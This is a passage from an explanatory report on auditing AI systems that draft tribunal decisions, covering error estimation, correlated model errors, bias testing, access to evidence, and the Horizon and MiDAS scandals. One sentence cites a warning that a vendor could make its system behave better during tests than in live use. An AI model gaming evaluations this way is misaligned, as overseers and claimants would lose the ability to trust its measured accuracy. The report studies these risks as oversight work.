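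An error that one reviewer misses is usually harder for the other to find too, but the estimate assumes that it isn't. Suppose the sample contains 60 errors, of which 30 are visible in the decision and 30 would be noticed only by someone who opens the exhibits. If neither reviewer opens the exhibits, they can still find 12 and 10 errors with 4 in common, and the formula still gives 30, because it estimates only the errors that these two reviewers could have found.

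Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam tested capture-recapture on software inspections in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*. They found that its assumptions don't fully hold and that it underestimates the remaining faults. According to *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Chun (2006), in *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model*, offers a version for reviewers whose findings are correlated, but an auditor with two reviewers and four shared errors has little data to fit it.

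For most audits, the estimate of 30 is best treated as a minimum, but it can be too high if the reviewers specialise. If one checks citations and the other checks dates, they may find only one error in common, and the formula would give 120. Both reviewers should do the whole check, and someone should confirm that each reported error is real.

The formula also gives no estimate when both reviewers report no errors, which is another reason to test them with seeded errors.

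### Comparing the tribunal with another system

Having a second AI system decide all 10,000 cases would cost much less than having people re-decide a few hundred. The auditor has good reason to read the cases where the second system disagrees with the tribunal. She learns much less from agreement, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark another's, the results overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the marker, because mistakes the two models shared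 were counted as correct.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when testing 15 models on 305 multiple-choice legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A few questions were unfair, including some about a document that the models didn't have. Two systems that receive the same incomplete case file may also agree on the wrong result.

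Outside law, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

The auditor should therefore give the second system the original files instead of the tribunal's extracted text, and have people read some of the cases on which the two systems agree as well as some on which they disagree. Suppose the systems disagree on 700 of 10,000 cases. People read 100 of the 700 at random and find 12 errors, which suggests 84 errors in all 700. They also read 300 of the other 9,300 and find three errors, which suggests 93. More than half of the estimated errors would then be in cases that a simple comparison of the two systems did not flag.

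### Paired cases

A single denial can't show whether the software would have granted the same appeal from someone with a different name. To find out, the auditor makes pairs of files that differ only in a legally irrelevant fact, such as the name, and runs both files in each pair through the system. Both should get the same result, unlike in an alteration test, where the result should change.

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale with Chinese criminal cases. It varied 65 characteristics, including the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial, to produce 177,100 versions of the case facts. At temperature 0, varying a characteristic changed the model's output in over 15% of cases on average. Some of those changes were probably noise, but a separate analysis of sentence lengths found systematic bias in 14 of 15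 models.

Most of the models were small or mid-sized and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about a tribunal's current software. More worryingly, the models whose sentences were closer to the real sentences showed more bias. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned patterns from human judgments.

The direction of the changes helps the auditor separate bias from noise. Suppose she takes 200 appeals and compares each with a copy that changes only the line stating whether the claimant has a lawyer. The result differs in 10 pairs. If the claimant without a lawyer does worse in five of them and better in the other five, noise is a good explanation. If the claimant without a lawyer does worse in nine, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

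It also helps to compare the effect of an irrelevant detail with that of a fact that should matter. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) swaps demographic details in criminal cases and compares how far the predicted outcome moves with the effect of legally relevant facts, such as the number of prior cases. For the tribunal, it would be alarming if changing a name moved the grant rate half as much as adding a medical letter did.

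A lawyer should confirm that the changed fact is legally irrelevant. Hu and colleagues excluded some crimes because it might not be. For example, a defendant's occupation can matter in a bribery case. Comparing paired cases also can't reveal a mistake that affects everyone equally, such as a misread deadline.

### Which method to use first

Few auditors have the resources to use every method, so the choice should depend on why the record might look perfect. An auditor with no particular suspicion should start with seeded errors, which take few resources and show whether the existing reviews catch errors.

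| Suspected cause of the perfect record | Method to use first | Result that would support the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers barely read the files | Seeded errors | They miss most seeds, including easy ones |
| Reviewers read the draft first and defer to it | Blind re-decision | Fresh adjudicators all reject results that the reviewers approved |
| Reviewers and software had the same incomplete file | Evidence inventory, then blind re-decision from the rebuilt file | Fresh adjudicators rely on evidence that was missing |
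| The reviewed cases were mostly easy | A new random sample with extra difficult cases | The error rate is much higher in the difficult cases |
| Staff withdraw or reclassify objections | Two independent reviewers who report directly to the auditor | They find errors in decisions that the tribunal counted as correct |
| Another AI model marked the decisions | Human review of a random sample on which the models agreed | People find errors that both models made |
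| The test cases leaked their results | Blind re-decision of pending appeals, with the software's drafts locked away | Accuracy is lower than on the old cases |
| The software repeats a bias in past decisions | Paired cases | An irrelevant fact moves results in one direction |
| None: the system may really be that accurate | Seeded errors, then blind re-decision | Reviewers catch most seeds, and fresh adjudicators find almost no errors |

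## Who may audit, what they may see, and what follows a failed audit

An auditor has to read the logs, rerun old cases and publish the results even if they are bad. Few people can do all three. A tribunal holds the records, but it has a reason not to publish bad results because they could damage its reputation. A claimant's expert would be willing to publish them but may never get access to the logs.

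### Choosing the auditor

| Auditor | Independence | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tribunal's own staff | Weak, because errors make their employer look bad | Know the law and the cases, but often not the software | Case files and most logs |
| The vendor | Weakest, because it wants to keep the contract | Knows the software best, but usually not the law | The software and any logs it hosts |
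| A higher court | Strong | Knows the law but needs help with software | Mostly the record in cases that somebody appeals |
| A public audit office | Strong if it reports to the legislature | Good at sampling and checking figures, but may have to hire specialists | Usually broad for agencies, often limited for courts |
| The parties' experts | Independent of the tribunal, but one side pays them | Depends on the budget | Whatever a court orders |

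For most agencies, the best auditor is a public audit office that hires a software specialist and some experienced adjudicators from elsewhere. GAO's work on the Board of Veterans' Appeals shows how much an outside office can find. The tribunal's staff can still do routine checks, such as comparing filing receipts with intake records, if the audit office repeats some of them. The vendor will have to help with reruns, but it shouldn't choose the cases or grade the results.

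A private arbitration body usually has no public auditor, so it has to hire its own. It should agree in advance that the auditor can publish the report without the body's approval.

### Judicial independence

Auditing a court is more delicate than auditing an agency because the government is a party to many of the court's cases and often controls its budget. If an office that answers to ministers could label rulings as errors, judges might rule in ways that avoid the label. European law therefore limits outside supervision of courts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars data protection authorities from supervising how courts handle personal data in their judicial work, and under the AI Act, market surveillance must not interfere with that work.

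The objection is strong when the auditor wants to grade a judge's reasoning, but much weaker when she wants to check whether an upload program loses photographs. Outsiders are also involved in the courts even without an audit. In England and Wales, an agency of the Ministry of Justice runs the courts' computer systems. A ministry or vendor whose software wrote every first draft would already have some influence over the decisions, and an audit could reveal how much.

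A judicial council, the body of judges that helps run the courts in many countries, could commission the audit. Outside specialists would test everything from filing to the draft and publish what they find. Judges from another court would do the blind re-decisions, and only the council would see results for individual judges. The auditor couldn't change any ruling, which would still require an appeal or reopening. Referees in an agency's appeals unit need protection from pressure too, but they already work for the executive, so there is less reason to keep a public audit office out.

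### What people get when they ask for access

People who distrust the software often have to ask a court for access to it. Cen and colleagues found 24 criminal proceedings with a dispute over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

The legal test for scientific evidence made little difference. Courts refused in 16 of 17 proceedings under tests based on whether scientists generally accept a method, and in three of four under the *Daubert* test, where judges also consider whether the method can be tested and how often it errs.

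In *Chubbs* (2015), a California appeal court reasoned that the defence could learn enough from patents, published articles and existing validation studies. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court pointed out that the developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies, and ordered disclosure. The defence in *Pickett* could also cite FST, a similar DNA program whose code another court had ordered released. Reviewers of that code had found an undocumented step that left out some of the DNA data, which could exaggerate the evidence of guilt. All three successful requests relied on such discoveries in comparable software, so these defendants benefited from access that others had already won.

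The 21 refusals concern one DNA program, so they don't show how often courts refuse in AI disputes generally. The three grants are also among the more recent rulings, so courts may be growing more willing to grant requests.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) addresses whether access helps people win their cases. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, covering 19 countries and seven fields, including employment, housing and government benefits. Stewart counted a case as a success if it ended in a judgment for the challengers, an injunction, a formal regulatory finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

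| Access to evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the resolved cases, challengers with some access succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), while those with none succeeded in one of 11 (9%). That one success was a Californian dispute over unemployment accounts, in which the state reversed mass lockouts after a public outcry.

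As Stewart acknowledges, this doesn't prove that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may grant access more readily when a claim looks strong. Stewart may also have coded some cases as having access because they were strong. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general.

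Stewart also coded every case alone. When Stewart recoded 50 of them two weeks later, the answer on access was the same for 47. That is good evidence that Stewart coded consistently, but a second person might have coded the cases differently. The totals differ slightly between two of the paper's tables.

Stewart's comparison of explanations with evidence is more useful to an auditor. Challengers with access to the evidence won 92% to 94% of the time, whether the organisation's explanation was detailed, partial or missing. The four challenges with a detailed explanation but no access all failed. That is a very small sample, but the result makes sense. If the warehouse worker reads that her account was "unsupported", she understands why she lost but still can't prove that her phone bill never reached the model.

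### Secrecy and the options short of full disclosure

Vendors argue that disclosure would be expensive and could let competitors copy their software, and that the logs contain other people's private information. They also say that published descriptions and validation studies should be enough, and that a human makes the decision anyway.

The argument about competitors is fair for source code and search settings but weak for the prompt in a claimant's own case, since much of that text is her own evidence. Privacy and cost are better reasons to limit a request than to refuse it. Validation studies can't show what happened to one person's file, especially if the developer wrote them.

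Auditors should first test the claim that a human makes the decisions. In a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, patients' families allege that a program called nH Predict cut off care when doctors should have made the decision. UnitedHealth says the program is only a guide. According to Cen and colleagues, the complaint alleges that staff refused to give patients their reports, saying the information was proprietary. In 2025, the company asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether doctors made the decisions about the named patients, but a magistrate judge refused. The limit would have excluded how often doctors overrode the program across all patients, which is the figure an auditor would want most.

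Courts can choose among several intermediate options:

- **Test access** lets someone submit altered files and see the results without seeing inside the software. Stewart proposes that people who receive an adverse decision should have 30 days to request this, with up to 50 queries on the version that decided their case.
- **A protective order** lets named experts inspect secret material but forbids them to use it for anything else. It would suit the code that decides which file types reach the model.
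- **Supervised inspection** keeps the material on the vendor's computers. In its copyright case against OpenAI, the *New York Times* and other newspapers spent over 150 hours searching training data this way before a deletion destroyed much of the value of their work. They blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed improper use of the system. Experts should keep copies of their results somewhere the vendor can't delete them.
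- **A court-appointed expert** works for the judge instead of either side, which helps claimants who can't afford their own. Bankova and Dimitrov (2026), in *The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings*, describe a bank fraud case in which a court in Sofia used such an expert, together with app logs, to work out how the fraud happened. If the court's own software is in question, another body should choose the expert.

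Stewart's limit of 50 queries is too low for a language model that gives varying answers. Running the original file 20 times and one altered version 20 times leaves only ten queries. Stewart's proposal would make a single change from rejection to acceptance grounds for an appeal, but in a close case that could happen by chance. Stewart also warns that a company could program its system to behave better during tests, as in the car industry's emissions scandal, so an auditor should compare test results with live ones.

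Cen and colleagues suggest a three-step test for judges. The judge first asks whether the claimant is unable to prove her case with the access she has but could prove it with the access the other side has. The judge then compares the benefit and risk of the requested access with those of the minimum access needed to reproduce the basis of her claim. Finally, the vendor can offer an alternative that would let her prove the same thing. It can even accept an adverse inference, which lets the court assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the vendor's case.

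The second step is less precise than it looks, because nobody can reliably quantify those benefits and risks. The third is practical. The warehouse worker could use the logged prompt and a few dozen reruns to find out what happened to her phone bill. She might need the intake code if the bill never reached the model and the tribunal couldn't explain why, but she wouldn't need the model's parameters.

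### New York's missing error rates

A court may ask for evidence about its tools and find that nobody has collected it. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the documents that govern or guide AI use in New York's courts, including court rules, bar association reports and training materials. Williams works for one of those courts.

The rules are fairly general. Under a model rule that individual judges can adopt, people who file documents are expected to understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations" and review its output carefully. The bar reports and training materials go further, telling lawyers to find out a tool's known error rate, calling for independent testing, and advising legal aid organisations to track their own error rates. Yet the state bar association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks aren't available.

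Williams found that the documents fill this gap with training, checklists, written policies, small private pilots and human review. The court system also approves tools for its own staff, but approval means a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case, a law firm had a written policy requiring its lawyers to check AI output independently, but one of them still filed invented material. The court ordered the lawyer to take training courses.

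Williams mostly covers what lawyers file rather than what tribunals decide, and only in one state. An auditor can count how many of 500 decisions omit an important exhibit even though every appeal is unique, so Williams goes too far in arguing that the sampling statistics of electronic disclosure don't apply to generated text because each document is unique. New York's court system already keeps the prompts that judges and staff write as records open to audit, which makes part of the auditor's job easier.

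### Rights to an explanation in Europe

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right depends on rules about high-risk systems that the Digital Omnibus postponed, so people probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

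A tribunal might satisfy Article 86 by explaining that software drafted the decision from the case file, that a referee approved it, and that the main ground was misconduct. All of that could be true even if the phone bill was missing from the file. The article doesn't mention lists of documents, logs or reruns, so a claimant should ask directly which of her documents the system received.

The GDPR may give her more. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. A tribunal could use an alteration test to provide that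 explanation. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

This right covers decisions made solely by automated means, so a tribunal could argue that the right doesn't apply because a human signs off on its decisions. The Court's 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling weakens that argument. The Court treated a credit score as a decision in itself if a lender draws strongly on it, and a referee who accepts 99% of drafts arguably draws strongly on them. As Stewart points out, *SCHUFA* did not address whether people can test the system.

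Neither right gives access to other people's cases. They may help a claimant discover that the software missed her evidence, but an auditor needs separate authority to find out how often that happens.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

British courts convicted more than 700 sub-postmasters (people who run local post offices) between 2000 and 2015, after Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, showed money missing from their branches. That figure comes from Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports over 900 wrongful prosecutions. The totals differ partly because bodies other than the Post Office also prosecuted.

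Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer was working properly before a court in England and Wales could admit a document the computer had produced. Since then, criminal courts have presumed that computers work correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The sub-postmasters had to find that evidence, but the Post Office had it and didn't disclose the bugs it knew about. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had argued for the change.

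In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice blamed the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that changing the presumption can't stop people from misleading a court. That is true, but under section 69 the Post Office would have had to make a positive case that Horizon worked. The ministry also worries about delay, since a fraud case can involve thousands of digital documents. A sensible rule could treat a text message differently from a balance that software has calculated.

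The ministry asked for views in January 2025. In February 2026, a House of Lords amendment proposed to bring back section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from a law reform charity, linked the amendment to future risks from AI as well as to Horizon. By the Lords debate of 10 March, the government seemed to prefer changing the Criminal Procedure Rules. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish complained that this would leave the presumption in place and asked the minister to pursue the civil rules too. The amendment covered only criminal evidence, so it would not have applied to benefit appeals.

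### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud by comparing claimants' records with employers'. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked. If she didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could find her guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. The penalty could be four times the benefits in question, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

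The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings.

| Who made the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That is about 44,000 wrong findings. People may have handled different kinds of cases from the ones the software decided alone, so the table can't show how many errors they prevented. But a 44% error rate is a strong argument against treating human involvement as proof of a sound decision.

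The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015, finished its review in 2017 and refunded about $21 million. Some claimants also sued for damages, and a court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings ended.

### What to do after a failed audit

The tribunal should decide before the audit which results will make it suspend the software, and who can order the suspension. Otherwise the people responsible for the backlog will decide under pressure. A partial suspension may be enough. If the software can't read photographs, for example, referees can write the decisions in cases with photographs while the software continues to draft the rest. If the auditor can't tell which cases are affected, the software should stop drafting all decisions.

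The tribunal must also suspend all routine deletion on the same day and ask the vendor to keep the model version available. Sub-postmasters are still suffering from missing records. In May 2026, the Department for Business & Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters* announced a process for people whose records of a Horizon shortfall are incomplete or unavailable. The process may accept less evidence than usual, which is fair when the claimants aren't to blame for the gap.

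Next, the tribunal finds the affected cases by searching the logs for traces of the fault. Suppose 1,000 of the hypothetical tribunal's appeals each year include a phone photograph, and the text-recognition program has been failing on some of them for three years. A search of those 3,000 cases finds 240 in which a photograph produced no text. In 150 of these, the person who sent the photograph lost, so the tribunal takes those first. The auditor also checks 200 of the other 2,760 cases at random. If she finds no further failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5%, or about 41 missed cases.

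The search has to include people who never appealed and decisions by other bodies that used the same software. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support. The department's review of those cases was still unfinished in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

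The tribunal then writes to everyone affected, by post as well as online, because Michigan made the mistake of sending messages to accounts that people weren't using. The letter should name the document that the software missed and explain that the tribunal will decide the case again without the person having to apply. If the law requires an application, the tribunal should enclose a completed form and extend the deadline. It should send the letters before it makes the new decisions, since someone may be about to lose her home because of an old one.

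Finally, people who didn't approve the original decisions decide the cases again from the full files, without seeing the software's drafts. They should start with people who are in custody, have no income, or are repaying money they may not owe. Some people may turn out to have won by mistake. Where the law allows, the tribunal should correct their future payments but not demand past payments back from anyone who did nothing wrong.

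A tribunal that defends its software after a failed audit can delay redress for years. *Computer Weekly* first reported sub-postmasters' complaints about Horizon in 2009, and the Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop them from proving that the system was at fault, according to its article *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The High Court found Horizon unreliable in 2019, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024. By 30 September 2026, the government had paid about £1.73 billion to over 14,000 people and settled 87% of claims, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The compensation scheme for people with quashed convictions will accept new claims until July 2027, 18 years after the first report.
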